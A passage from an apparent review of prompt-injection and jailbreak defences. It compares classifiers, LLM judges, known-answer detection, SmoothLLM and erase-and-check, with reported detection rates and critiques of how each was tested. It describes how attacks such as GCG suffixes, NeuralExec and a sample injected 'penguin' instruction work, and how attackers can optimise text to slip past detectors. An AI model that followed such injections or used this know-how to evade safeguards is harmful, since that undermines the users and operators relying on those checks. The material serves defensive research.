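Munirathinam then generated 50 new business documents from templates and put injections into 30 of them, written in the same tone as the surrounding text. The style detector alone caught none. The rules, sequence alignment and the style detector together caught 22, or 73%, and wrongly flagged two of the 20 clean documents. The combination caught every attempt to leak data, change the model's role or misuse a tool, but only one of six attempts to extract the system prompt.

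This test is fairer than the first, but small. Its 30 attacks give a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 86% for the detection rate, and its 20 clean documents give one of about 3% to 30% for the false positive rate. The documents also came from templates, so they probably vary less than real business writing.

Prakash and colleagues report much better results for a system with three layers: pattern rules, a semantic layer that combines similarity search with a trained classifier, and a check on the model's output. They tested it on the same 116 deepset prompts as Munirathinam. The abstract gives a recall of 0.950 and a precision of 1.000, but these figures are for a version with only the first two layers, which caught 57 of 60 attacks and flagged none of the 56 clean prompts. Adding the output check caught no more attacks overall and caused one false alarm, which reduced precision to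 0.983.

It is also unclear what the rules and the similarity search contributed, because the two-layer system had the same results as the trained classifier alone after its final round of training. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, caught 56 attacks, one fewer than the two-layer system, and raised no false alarms.

Munirathinam's rules and sequence alignment caught only 14 of the same 60 attacks. A likely reason for the difference is that Prakash and colleagues trained their models, including the logistic regression, on 546 other prompts from deepset, so the models could learn what attacks in that collection look like. Their result is good evidence that a trained model can recognise other attacks of the same kind, but weak evidence that it can recognise injections in emails or web pages. Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that relying on one dataset limits how far their findings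 generalise.

The perfect precision also doesn't establish a low false positive rate, because the test included only 56 clean prompts. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of clean prompts would still raise no false alarms in about one in 18 tests of this size.

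## How do trained classifiers and language models detect injections?

A classifier can learn from labelled examples what attacks look like, instead of relying on handwritten pattern rules. A developer can also ask a general-purpose language model whether a text contains an injection, or give the model a small task along with the text and check whether it still completes the task. These approaches differ in how much they cost to run and in what counts as an injection, so the detection rate for one is a poor guide to the others.

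### Fine-tuned classifiers

Most trained detectors are built on an encoder, a fairly small language model of the same type as Google's BERT. It represents a text as numbers instead of continuing it. The encoder splits the text into tokens, puts a special marker in front, and turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. Its layers then mix the vectors repeatedly, so that "ignore" ends up with a different vector in "ignore the typo" and in "ignore your instructions". After the last layer, the marker's vector serves as a summary of the whole text. From it the classifier computes one number for each class, $z_b$ for benign and $z_m$ for malicious, and converts them into a score between 0 and 1:

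$$p(x) = \frac{e^{z_m}}{e^{z_b} + e^{z_m}}$$

If $z_m$ is 2 and $z_b$ is −1, the score is 0.95.

Developers fine-tune an encoder, already trained on general language, on texts labelled as injections or benign. For each text, the training program adjusts the model to reduce $-\log$ of the score for the correct label. The classifier therefore learns whatever features separate the two sets of examples, even if they have little to do with prompt injection.

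A classifier's score can overstate the chance that an email contains an injection if injections were more common in the training texts than in the inbox. Suppose a fifth of the training texts contained one, and the scores are accurate for that mix. A score of 0.95 then corresponds to odds of 19 to 1, which is 76 times the starting odds of 1 to 4. In an inbox where one email in 100 contains an injection, the starting odds are 1 to 99, and multiplying them by 76 gives a probability of about 43%. In practice, operators treat the score as a ranking and set the threshold on clean texts, as they do for perplexity.

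#### Prompt Guard

Meta has released two generations of a classifier called Prompt Guard. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the original as an encoder with 86 million parameters and separate classes for jailbreaks and indirect injections. Prompt Guard 2 has only two classes, "benign" and "malicious". According to its model card, *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, a text is malicious if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not it is harmful or likely to work. Meta dropped the separate injection class because detecting anything that might cause a model to follow unintended instructions proved too broad a goal to be useful.

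The penguin instruction in the lunch email asks for an extra remark but doesn't tell the assistant to disregard anything. If Prompt Guard 2 let the email through, that would be correct under Meta's definition but would be a miss in a test of prompt injection detection.

Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) explain the choice in *LlamaFirewall*, the paper on Meta's wider set of defences for agents. Explicit override attempts are easier to detect than attacks that quietly redirect an agent, because they are repetitive and full of recognisable patterns. For the quieter attacks, the paper proposes a separate tool that checks the agent's reasoning while it works.

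Meta trained Prompt Guard 2 on public collections of web text, ordinary prompts and attacks, plus synthetic injections and attacks found by testing earlier versions. It also changed the training objective to reduce false alarms on unfamiliar text. The addition uses a quantity called energy, which in its usual form is

$$E(x) = -\log\left(e^{z_b} + e^{z_m}\right)$$

Energy is very negative when either of the classifier's two outputs is large. Meta penalises very negative energy on benign training examples, which makes the classifier less likely to overfit to them.

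The model card gives results on a private collection of English jailbreaks and benign texts, built from different datasets than the training data.

| Version | AUC | Detection rate at a 1% false positive rate | Time for 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.987 | 21.2% | 92 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86 million parameters | 0.998 | 97.5% | 92 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22 million parameters | 0.995 | 88.7% | 19 ms |

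The AUC, the ranking measure used earlier for perplexity, barely changed between versions, but the detection rate more than quadrupled. This can happen because the threshold for a 1% false positive rate depends only on the highest-scoring 1% of clean texts. If a few clean texts score extremely high, the threshold has to be even higher, and most attacks fall below it. Chennabasappa and colleagues report an AUC of 0.98 for the larger new model, but that figure is probably missing a digit.

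The 97.5% is a rate for jailbreaks, and outsiders can't check it because the collection is private. Meta also tested the detectors in AgentDojo, the environment for testing agents, with thresholds that reduced the agent's usefulness by 3%. Prompt Guard 1 prevented 67.6% of attacks, and the two new versions prevented 81.2% and 78.4%. The 67.6% and 78.4% fall in the review's 60–80% range, but they are rates of attacks prevented, not detected.

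#### Long inputs

Prompt Guard 2 can process only 512 tokens at a time, or roughly a page of English. Meta's developer documentation, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, recommends splitting longer texts into segments and scanning them in parallel. The obvious rule is to flag the whole text if any segment scores above the threshold.

Each segment is another opportunity for a false alarm. If the false positive rate per segment is $q$ and the errors are independent, the rate for a clean text of $n$ segments is

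$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of segments, a document of about 10,000 tokens, split into 20 segments, has an 18% chance of a false alarm. The real figure may be lower, since segments of the same document resemble each other and their errors are probably correlated. Splitting can also cut a payload in two so that neither half looks suspicious. Overlapping the segments reduces this risk but creates more of them to scan.

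#### The trigger-word shortcut

Protect AI, a security company, offers a widely used classifier built on DeBERTa, the same family of encoders as Prompt Guard. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) gave it a harmless question about whether a programmer could ignore a warning in some code. The classifier put most of its attention on the word "ignore" and flagged the question as an injection. Prompt Guard 1 also flagged a harmless sentence containing "ignore".

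This is a shortcut. If "ignore" is common in the attacks and rare in the clean texts, a classifier can do well in training by reacting to the word alone. To measure the problem, Li and Liu built NotInject, the collection of harmless texts on which Munirathinam tested pattern rules. They ranked words by frequency in a set of benign texts and in a set of attacks, and computed the difference for each word $w$:

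$$\Delta r(w) = R_b(w) - R_m(w)$$

A word that ranks 2,000th in the benign texts and 50th in the attacks has a rank difference of 1,950, which makes it a likely trigger. Three human evaluators and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, removed unsuitable words from the list. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless texts, 113 with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three. Li and Liu checked them all by hand.

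The next table converts their accuracy figures into detection and false positive rates. The attacks come from two other collections, PINT and BIPIA.

| Detector | Attacks flagged | Ordinary clean texts flagged | NotInject texts flagged | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 97% | 73% | 99% | 15 ms |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 49% | 14% | 43% | 16 ms |
| Lakera Guard, a commercial service | 53% | 9% | 12% | 710 ms |
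| GPT-4o, asked for a verdict | 79% | 9% | 13% | 7,907 ms |
| Li and Liu's detector | 77% | 14% | 13% | 15 ms |

Prompt Guard 1 caught nearly every attack, but it also flagged 336 of the 339 harmless texts, which made it almost useless at this threshold. Its injection class, since abandoned, may be part of the cause, because ordinary requests to a chatbot are also instructions. Munirathinam's pattern rules flagged far fewer of these texts, probably because they match whole phrases rather than single words. Prompt Guard 2 seems to have largely fixed the problem. The software organisation Mozilla.ai, on its page *Prompt Guard*, reports that this version has a false positive rate of 3% on NotInject.

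Li and Liu's own detector, originally called InjecGuard and later PIGuard, also uses DeBERTa. They trained it on 61,089 benign texts and 15,666 injections from 20 public datasets, including 435 examples that GPT-4o-mini wrote to cover neglected formats such as spreadsheets and log files. These examples raised the detection rate from 70% to 76%, but they also raised the false alarm rate on NotInject from 25% to 36%, so more varied attack data had made the shortcut worse.

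To remedy this, Li and Liu look for trigger words by giving the trained classifier every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an injection, so any token the classifier flags reveals a bias. They then have GPT-4o-mini write harmless texts that combine the flagged tokens, add 1,000 of these to the training data as benign examples, and retrain the classifier from scratch.

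False alarms on NotInject fell from 36% to 13%, and the detection rate rose slightly, to 77%. Retraining from scratch was important, because further training of the biased classifier reduced false alarms only to 32%. An established method for removing shortcuts also reduced false alarms to 13%, but its detection rate was only 66%.

The remedy clearly works on NotInject, but the test probably favours PIGuard. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the corrective training examples and the test texts, and Li and Liu refer to the same prompt for both. None of the competing detectors had this advantage. The 13% is for texts that Li and Liu deliberately made difficult, but the 14% for ordinary clean texts would already be a serious problem in an inbox.

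Li and Liu state that PIGuard beats the Protect AI detector by 30.8%. This is a relative difference. PIGuard averages 83.5% across the three accuracies and the Protect AI detector averages 63.8%, a gap of about 20 percentage points.

### A language model as judge

A general-purpose language model can act as a detector without further training. In a prompt that includes the text, the developer asks whether it contains injected instructions, then treats the model's answer as the verdict.

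This can fail badly with a weak model. In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) asked Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, a plain yes/no question about clean texts from seven standard language tasks, such as summarising news and recognising spam. The model wrongly flagged 89% to 100% of the texts, depending on the task. In Li and Liu's test, GPT-4o wrongly flagged only 9% of ordinary clean texts.

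#### PromptArmor

Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *PromptArmor* that earlier studies underestimated this approach because they used older models and careless prompts. Their system uses a separate "guardrail" model to find and remove the injected passage so that the agent can still do the user's task.

With the lunch email, the guardrail model first checks whether the text contains an injection. If so, it copies out the passage, here the sentence about penguins. The copy may differ slightly from the original in spacing or punctuation, so an exact search could fail. PromptArmor therefore builds a regular expression from the copied words that allows any characters between them, and deletes the match. This could presumably also delete legitimate text that lies between the matched words. The agent then summarises what is left.

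Shi and colleagues tested PromptArmor on AgentDojo, which combines user tasks and attacker goals into 629 scenarios. They used four standard attack templates and ran the agent on GPT-4.1.

| Guardrail model | Injected tool results flagged | Clean tool results flagged | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.5% |
| GPT-3.5, no definition of prompt injection | 39.8% | 0.1% | 34.5% |
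| GPT-3.5, with a definition | 84.3% | 11.2% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| o4-mini | 99.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

The detection rates are averages over the four templates, while the attack success rate counts a scenario as a success if any template works.

GPT-4.1 can detect these attacks even though they work on it when it acts as an agent. As an agent, it treats an injected instruction as one more instruction to follow, but as a guardrail, it is prompted to inspect the same text. Under attack, the agent completed 72% of user tasks with GPT-4.1 as the guardrail, compared with 64% with no defence. A filter that discarded every flagged tool result would have lost the information in it.

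Prompt wording greatly affected the results of the oldest model, GPT-3.5, which had not learned the term "prompt injection". Adding a definition more than doubled its detection rate but also raised its false positive rate from 0.1% to 11.2%. A judge that answers yes or no has no numerical threshold to adjust. Changing the prompt can partly substitute for adjusting a threshold, but the effects are much less predictable.

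Detection accuracy also depended on model size. Shi and colleagues tested three models from the open Qwen3 family, each with and without a reasoning step. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, wrongly flagged 63% of clean results without reasoning and missed 76% of attacks with it. Reasoning reduced the 8-billion-parameter model's miss rate from 27% to 16%. The 32-billion-parameter model rarely flagged clean results or missed attacks, with or without reasoning, and both error rates were close to zero.

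These are the best results of any detector in this section, and the gap between models is too large to be an artifact of one test. But a detection rate above 99% for four well-known templates doesn't imply a similar rate for injections written like ordinary emails. The templates are easy to recognise because they contain phrases and headings that most emails and bank records don't. AgentDojo has also been public since 2024, so newer models could have been trained on it. Shi and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 for memorisation by giving it the beginnings of AgentDojo texts and comparing its continuations with the originals. Only 3.5% of the continuations were similar enough to suggest memorisation, so it probably doesn't explain the result.

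For comparison, the Protect AI classifier caught 78% of the same attacks but flagged 28% of the clean tool results.

#### CourtGuard

*CourtGuard* (Wu and Maslowski, 2025) tries to reduce false alarms by having one model argue that the text is an injection and another argue that it is harmless. A third model reads both arguments and gives the verdict. Wu and Maslowski used the same language model for all three roles and compared the result with a single judge. They tested on 5,000 attacks from the public email challenge LLMail-Inject and 330 of the NotInject texts.

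| Model | Attacks flagged, single judge | Attacks flagged, CourtGuard | NotInject flagged, single judge | NotInject flagged, CourtGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 96% | 74% | 42% | 26% |
| Llama 3.3, 8 billion | 60% | 15% | 9% | 5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 17% | 26% | 1% | 1% |

With Gemma and Llama, CourtGuard raised fewer false alarms but missed many more attacks. Wu and Maslowski suggest that a single judge often settles on a verdict early in its answer, whereas CourtGuard's judge must address the argument that the text is harmless. This may be true, but a higher threshold for flagging text would also reduce both false alarms and detections. These results are therefore weak evidence that the debate helps the detector tell attacks from clean text.

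The choice of model had a larger effect than the debate. A single judge caught between 17% and 96% of the same attacks, depending on the model. The prompts may account for part of the difference, because Wu and Maslowski refined them on Gemma and then reused them for the other two models.

Wu and Maslowski also tested both systems on a collection of jailbreaks and benign prompts from the company Qualifire. CourtGuard again missed more attacks than the single judge with every model, but how many more is uncertain because the paper's tables disagree. For CourtGuard with Gemma, one table gives a detection rate of 65% and another gives 83%. They conclude that the single judge is the better detector overall.

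#### The cost of the extra calls

A judge adds at least one model call for each text it checks. An agent that receives ten tool results needs ten extra calls with a single judge and 30 with CourtGuard. CourtGuard's two opposing models can run at the same time, however. In Li and Liu's tests, GPT-4o took 7.9 seconds per text, about 500 times as long as PIGuard. Liu and colleagues measured 1.6 seconds per text for Mistral-7B on their own hardware, about a tenth of the 15.3 seconds the protected model took to do its task.

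A delay of a second or two may be acceptable for an agent that works for several minutes, but it is harder to justify for a service that scans every incoming email. Wu and Maslowski propose computing the verdict while the protected model is already working. This is possible if the application takes no action before the verdict arrives. PromptArmor can't save time this way, because the agent has to wait for the cleaned text.

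### Known-answer detection

Known-answer detection also uses a language model. It tries to detect injections by giving the model the text and checking whether the model still does its assigned task, rather than by asking the model whether the text contains an injection.

1. The detector picks a random string as a secret key, for instance seven capital letters.
2. It writes a prompt that tells a detection model to repeat the key once while ignoring the text that follows, and adds the email under test.
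3. The detection model, which is separate from the protected model, produces its output.
4. The detector searches the output for the key. If the key is there, the email counts as clean and goes to the protected model. If it is missing, the detector flags the email.

With a clean lunch email, the detection model has only one instruction to follow, and it repeats the key. With the penguin instruction, it may write about penguins instead. In symbols, if $g$ is the detection model, $s^d$ the instruction to repeat the key, and $k$ the key, the detector $h$ is

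$$h(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } k \notin g(s^d \oplus x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The key has to be secret, because otherwise an attacker could include it in the payload. Seven random capital letters allow about 8 billion keys, so an attacker has almost no chance of guessing the right one.

The method makes two kinds of error. The detection model may fail to repeat the key when the text is clean, particularly if the text contains a question or looks like a task, which causes a false alarm. The model may also repeat the key despite an injection, either because it doesn't follow the payload or because it does both tasks, so the detector misses the attack. In tests with an unmodified Mistral-7B, Liu and colleagues found false positive rates of 1–10% on the seven tasks. Against NeuralExec, an attack that searches automatically for effective wording, the miss rate averaged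 between 0% and 21%, depending on the injected task.

Developers usually train language models to resist injections, but a detection model that resists an injection keeps repeating the key, so the detector misses the injection.

#### DataSentinel

DataSentinel exploits this by training the detection model to be easier to hijack. During training, a simulated attacker rewrites injected texts to escape detection, and a defender updates the detection model in response.

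Both players use a loss $\ell(k, g(\cdot))$, which is small when the detection model is likely to output the key and large otherwise. The loss is about 0.1 if the model gives the key a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the probability is 0.01.

The simulated attacker starts with a user's task, which has instruction $s^t$ and data $x^t$, and wants the protected model $f$ to give the answer $y^e$ to an injected task instead. The attacker looks for an injected text $\tilde{x}$ that maximises

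$$A(\tilde{x}, g) = -\ell(k, g(s^d \oplus \tilde{x})) - \alpha\, \ell(y^e, f(s^t \oplus \tilde{x}))$$

The first term is high when the detection model still repeats the key, which means the text passes as clean. The second is high when the protected model gives the attacker's answer. The number $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Without the second term, the attacker could score well by submitting harmless text.

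The defender chooses the detection model to solve

$$\min_g \left[ \operatorname{mean}\, \max_{\tilde{x}} A(\tilde{x}, g) + \beta \operatorname{mean}\, \ell(k, g(s^d \oplus x^t)) \right]$$

The first mean is over pairs of user and injected tasks, and the second is over clean texts. The defender looks for a detection model that repeats the key when the text is clean but fails to repeat it when the text contains an injection, even if the attacker chose the injected text to make the model repeat the key. $\beta$ sets the weight given to clean texts. Without the last term, a model that never repeated the key would be ideal, even though it would flag every text.

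Liu and colleagues can't solve this exactly, so training alternates between the attacker and the defender. In each round, the attacker uses GCG, the automatic search method described earlier, to improve a short string that links the honest text to the payload. The defender then adjusts the detection model to the resulting texts. Three rounds were enough, and training took about three hours on a single graphics card, which would cost about $0.90 to rent.

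The simulated attacker knows the key, which a real attacker would not, so the training attacks are harder to detect in one respect. However, the simulated attacker can change only the linking string and uses the same string for all pairs of tasks. These restrictions keep the computation for the search manageable but make the attacks weaker than they could be.

For the test, Liu and colleagues used nine existing attacks to create 35,700 injected texts, mostly by pairing each of seven user tasks with each of seven injected tasks. DataSentinel missed at most 7% of the injected texts in any pairing and usually none. It flagged at most 1% of the clean texts for any task. Prompt Guard 1 missed none of the NeuralExec attacks, but it flagged 60–100% of the clean texts.

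A more informative comparison in the DataSentinel paper is with an ordinary classifier built from the same Mistral-7B model. Both systems learned from 500 news texts in the same summarisation dataset. The classifier wrongly flagged between 10% and 98% of clean texts, depending on the task, apparently because it had learned what the news texts looked like. DataSentinel worked on all seven tasks, probably because repeating a key is the same job whatever the text is about.

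The test still covered a narrow range of texts. It used only 100 clean examples per task, all from standard research datasets, and most were much shorter than a web page or a long email. In the AgentDojo tests by Shi and colleagues, DataSentinel had a false positive rate of 0.1% but missed 49% of the attacks.

Liu and colleagues themselves found that DataSentinel missed 87% of attacks when the user's task and the injected task were both to judge the sentiment of a text and the attacker optimised the text against the detector. In this case the attacker doesn't need an instruction, only text that misleads the protected model about the sentiment. Such text contains nothing to make the detection model drop the key.

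### Wording, intent and effect

A fine-tuned classifier relies mostly on wording, although its encoder also takes context into account. Like the pattern rules, it can easily misclassify both the security bulletin and the penguin instruction. It usually receives only the text to be checked, without the user's request, so it can't tell whether an instruction belongs to the task.

A language model acting as a judge can take apparent intent into account. It can recognise that the bulletin quotes an attack to warn about it, and that penguins have nothing to do with a request to summarise a lunch email. Shi and colleagues argue that a guardrail model can compare a suspicious passage with the user's task even when the wording looks innocent. But the judge has to infer intent from the request, and intent can be ambiguous, as with the configuration files that some agents are supposed to follow.

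Known-answer detection judges text by its effect on a model, not by a description of what attacks look like, so in principle it can catch an instruction in unfamiliar wording. But if the detection model follows the attack quoted in the bulletin, the detector will raise a false alarm, because it can't account for why the attack was quoted.

DataSentinel also monitors a separate detection model rather than the one that does the user's work. The detection model is deliberately made vulnerable to injections, so it may follow an instruction that the protected model would ignore. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, point out that existing detectors generally lead an application to refuse texts containing such instructions, even though the protected model would have completed the user's task correctly. These unnecessary refusals could be common with recent models, because plain injections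 rarely succeeded in the tests by Ye and colleagues.

BASIS, a method from Qin and colleagues, therefore measures the protected model itself. While the model processes the input, before it writes anything, BASIS records how each part of the model divides its attention between the developer's instruction and the outside data. One simple classifier predicts from these measurements whether the data contain an injection, and another predicts whether the model will follow it. BASIS rejects the text only if both predictions are yes. In tests on six open models, it refused far fewer of the texts that the model would have handled safely, while still detecting nearly all injections. BASIS needs the model's internal attention values, so an application that uses a commercial model over the internet generally can't apply it.

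## Do defences that rewrite or mark the input detect anything?

Most defences that rewrite or mark the input don't detect attacks. Paraphrasing, retokenisation and Spotlighting change the text without classifying it, and SmoothLLM checks the protected model's responses. Erase-and-check is the only one of these five methods that classifies the input. Geng and colleagues list all of them except retokenisation as input preprocessing, the category for which they report detection rates of 60–80%.

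All the original tests except the one of Spotlighting used jailbreaks.

| Method | Problem in the original test | Reported metric | Does the metric give a detection rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | Jailbreaks | Attack success rate | No |
| Retokenisation | Jailbreaks | Attack success rate | No |
| SmoothLLM | Jailbreaks | Attack success rate | No |
| Erase-and-check | Jailbreaks | Share of harmful prompts flagged | Yes, for harmful prompts |
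| Spotlighting | Indirect injections | Attack success rate | No |

### Paraphrasing

Jain and colleagues tested paraphrasing on GCG jailbreaks, which add a 20-token machine-generated suffix to a harmful request. GPT-3.5 rewrote the whole prompt, and the protected model received only the rewritten version.

The suffix depends on its exact tokens and has no meaning for a paraphraser to preserve, so GPT-3.5 usually dropped it. The request kept its meaning. In one example, a request for a plan to hack into a secure network became a request for a strategy to breach a protected one. The protected model then received an ordinary harmful request, which many models have learned to refuse.

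The table gives the share of harmful requests that each protected model fulfilled.

| Protected model | With suffix | With suffix, after paraphrasing | Without suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing cancelled nearly all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. Alpaca fulfilled 95% of the requests even without a suffix, so removing it could hardly help.

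The review's formula, one minus the attack success rate, would turn these results into 95% for Vicuna, 67% for Guanaco and 12% for Alpaca. All three tests used the same paraphraser, so the differences come from the protected models.

GPT-3.5 sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful request, which explains Alpaca's small improvement. An application could count these refusals as detections, but they would indicate harmful content, not injections.

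A faithful paraphrase of the lunch email keeps the injected instruction because its meaning is clear, just as a paraphrase of a jailbreak keeps the harmful request. Paraphrasing can still help against a jailbreak by exposing the harmful request, which the protected model can then refuse. But the injected instruction is still an attack when stated plainly, and the model has no reason to refuse a request for a remark about penguins.

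Liu and colleagues nevertheless thought paraphrasing might help by breaking up the devices that surround many injected instructions, such as separators, a fake answer to the user's task, or a sentence telling the model to ignore that task. But when they scored how well GPT-4 performed the injected task, on a scale from 0 to 1, injections without any such device averaged 0.62, compared with 0.70 for those with a fake answer. A paraphrase that removed every device could therefore leave most of the attack's effect in place. Across their tests, prevention methods, including paraphrasing and retokenisation, had limited effect, seriously reduced performance on the user's task, or both.

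The paraphraser is also a language model that reads the payload. Jain and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 occasionally answered a harmless instruction instead of rewording it, and it could presumably answer an injected one too. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) raises the general concern that using an auxiliary model for defence creates another model to defend. Jain and colleagues also got a machine-generated string through a paraphraser whose parameters they knew.

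Paraphrasing worsened the protected models' answers to ordinary instructions by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. That loss is easier to accept if the application paraphrases only the prompts that a detector has flagged, as Jain and colleagues suggest.

### Retokenisation

A tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, usually starts with small pieces and merges them into larger ones. Jain and colleagues made it skip some merges at random, so that "studying" might reach the model as "study" and "ing". The characters stay the same, but the model receives a different sequence of tokens from the one GCG optimised.

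With 40% of the merges skipped, the attack success rate fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but rose from 70% to 78% on Falcon. Vicuna also fulfilled 11% of harmful requests that had no suffix, up from 6%. Jain and colleagues suspect that safety training works less well on text with unusual token boundaries.

In a benchmark that compares answers to ordinary instructions, the defence lowered Vicuna's win rate from 54% to 48% and Guanaco's from 53% to 49%. These losses are modest, but the defence also gave limited protection.

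Retokenisation is even less promising against a plainly written injection. According to Liu and colleagues, it leaves common words intact and mainly breaks up rare ones. An instruction in everyday English would reach the model nearly unchanged.

### SmoothLLM

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, exploited the same fragility by changing characters at random. In their tests, changing about 10% of the characters in a GCG suffix could reduce the attack success rate to below 1%. One altered copy of the prompt may not stop an attack, so SmoothLLM uses several.

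1. It makes $N$ copies of the prompt and changes a random share of the characters in each, for instance 10%.
2. The protected model responds to every copy.
3. A judge labels each response as jailbroken or not.
4. SmoothLLM takes a majority vote and returns a random response from the winning side.

If $Q_j$ is the $j$th copy, $f$ the protected model and $J$ the judge, which returns 1 for a jailbroken response, the vote is

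$$V = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} J(f(Q_j)) > \frac{1}{2} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose $N$ is 10, and the model refuses eight copies of an attack but gives a harmful answer to the other two. The average is 0.2, so $V$ is 0 and the user receives one of the eight refusals.

The vote helps if the attack fails on most copies. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that it fails on any one of them. A tie counts in favour of the defence, so with ten independent copies the defence succeeds with probability

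$$\sum_{t=5}^{10} \binom{10}{t} \alpha^t (1-\alpha)^{10-t}$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.8, this is 99.4%. If $\alpha$ is 0.3, it is 15%, so the vote does worse than a single altered copy.

GCG attacks are an easy case because much of the prompt is fragile. The attacks on Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix, so changing 16 characters at random alters about nine in the suffix on average. An ordinary English instruction usually remains readable with a similar number of typing errors, so $\alpha$ would probably be low for the lunch email.

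Without a defence, GCG succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. When SmoothLLM used more than six copies of the prompt with random character replacements, both rates fell below 1%. Two copies reduced them to about 14% and 3%. Against PAIR, an attack that produces meaningful prompts instead of gibberish, SmoothLLM only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, but it cut the rate on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29.

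These figures depend partly on the judge. When heavy changes made a prompt unreadable, the model often replied that the prompt contained unrelated words, and some judges counted that reply as a jailbreak. This could raise the measured success rate even though the model had produced nothing harmful.

SmoothLLM's vote doesn't separate attacks from clean prompts, although Robey and colleagues describe combining the responses as a way to detect adversarial inputs. $V$ is 0 for an ordinary question and also for an attack that the random changes have defeated. $V$ is 1 only when most copies produce a jailbroken response, which means the defence has failed, and SmoothLLM then returns one of those responses. A developer could build a detector by checking whether the original prompt and its copies lead to different responses, but its detection and false positive rates would have to be measured separately.

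Robey and colleagues propose a variant that has the same ambiguity. To preserve quality, it returns the response to the unaltered prompt whenever the vote is 0. As described, it would return the original harmful response even when the attack had been defeated. They report that the variant is about as robust as the standard version, so the description may omit a step.

Ten copies require ten responses from the protected model, which is a lot of computation for a defence that runs on every input. The random changes also damage ordinary requests. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, accuracy on a test of physical common sense fell from 77% to 70% for Llama 2 and from 77% to 72% for Vicuna. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes character changes as moderately protective against attacks like PAIR and proposes transformations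 that preserve meaning instead. Those may damage ordinary requests less, but they would also preserve a plain injection.

For use against injections, SmoothLLM would need a different judge, because a jailbreak judge would pass the remark about penguins in all ten responses.

### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposes erase-and-check, a method that does classify prompts, using a safety filter that labels text as harmful or safe. In its simplest form, erase-and-check applies the filter to the whole prompt, then deletes up to $d$ tokens from the end, one at a time, and applies the filter again after each deletion. It flags the prompt if the filter labels any version harmful.

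Suppose the filter recognises a harmful request $P$, and an attacker adds a suffix $a$ that makes the filter miss it. If the suffix has three tokens and $d$ is at least three, one of the versions that erase-and-check tests is exactly $P$. The filter flags that version, so erase-and-check flags the attack. This works for every possible suffix of up to $d$ tokens.

The same argument gives a guarantee for a whole collection of prompts. If $h$ is the filter and $H_d$ is erase-and-check, each returning 1 for harmful, then on average over the harmful prompts

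$$\operatorname{mean}\, H_d(P \oplus a) \;\geq\; \operatorname{mean}\, h(P) \qquad \text{whenever } |a| \leq d$$

The right-hand side is the filter's detection rate on plain harmful prompts, so Kumar and colleagues could calculate the guaranteed rate without running any attacks. The guaranteed rate was 92% on 520 harmful prompts with Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 harmful prompts with DistilBERT, a small encoder they fine-tuned for the job.

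The guarantee depends on that measurement. The filter caught all 120 test prompts, but its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%, and the test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts. The guarantee covers additions to a prompt that the filter recognises, not rewordings of that prompt. If an attacker rewords the request so that the filter misses it even without a suffix, deleting tokens from the end may not help.

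#### Cost

The number of checks grows slowly with $d$ if the added tokens are all at the end, but quickly if they could be elsewhere. For a 100-token text with $d = 20$, the numbers are as follows.

| Where the attacker may add up to 20 tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 1,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | About 7 × 10²⁰ |

Even with the fast DistilBERT filter, protection against two scattered tokens took 0.32 seconds per prompt, and protection against six took 28 seconds.

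Each version checked also adds a chance of a false alarm. With $d$ up to 30 and additions only at the end, erase-and-check wrongly flagged no more than about 3% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 2% with DistilBERT. When the added block could be anywhere, accuracy on safe prompts fell faster with Llama 2 as $d$ grew, and Kumar and colleagues tested it only up to $d = 12$. DistilBERT still wrongly flagged about 2% at $d = 30$, probably because they had also trained it on shortened versions of safe prompts.

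Three variants of the method need less computation but give up the guarantee. In tests with GCG attacks on the DistilBERT filter, a 20-token suffix reduced the filter's own detection rate to zero. Checking a random 30% of the shortened prompts restored it to over 90%. Repeatedly deleting the token whose removal most increased the filter's harmfulness score raised it to 94%, and using the filter's gradients to choose deletions raised it to 76%. The 76% is a real detection rate within the review's range, but it applies to harmful requests disguised with a machine-generated suffix.

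#### Why the guarantee doesn't carry over to injected emails

The proof of the guarantee for jailbreaks relies on deleting the added tokens to expose the harmful request they hide. This proof does not carry over to indirect injection, where the added tokens are the harmful part and the original email is harmless. Deleting the penguin instruction leaves an ordinary message about lunch, which the filter should pass.

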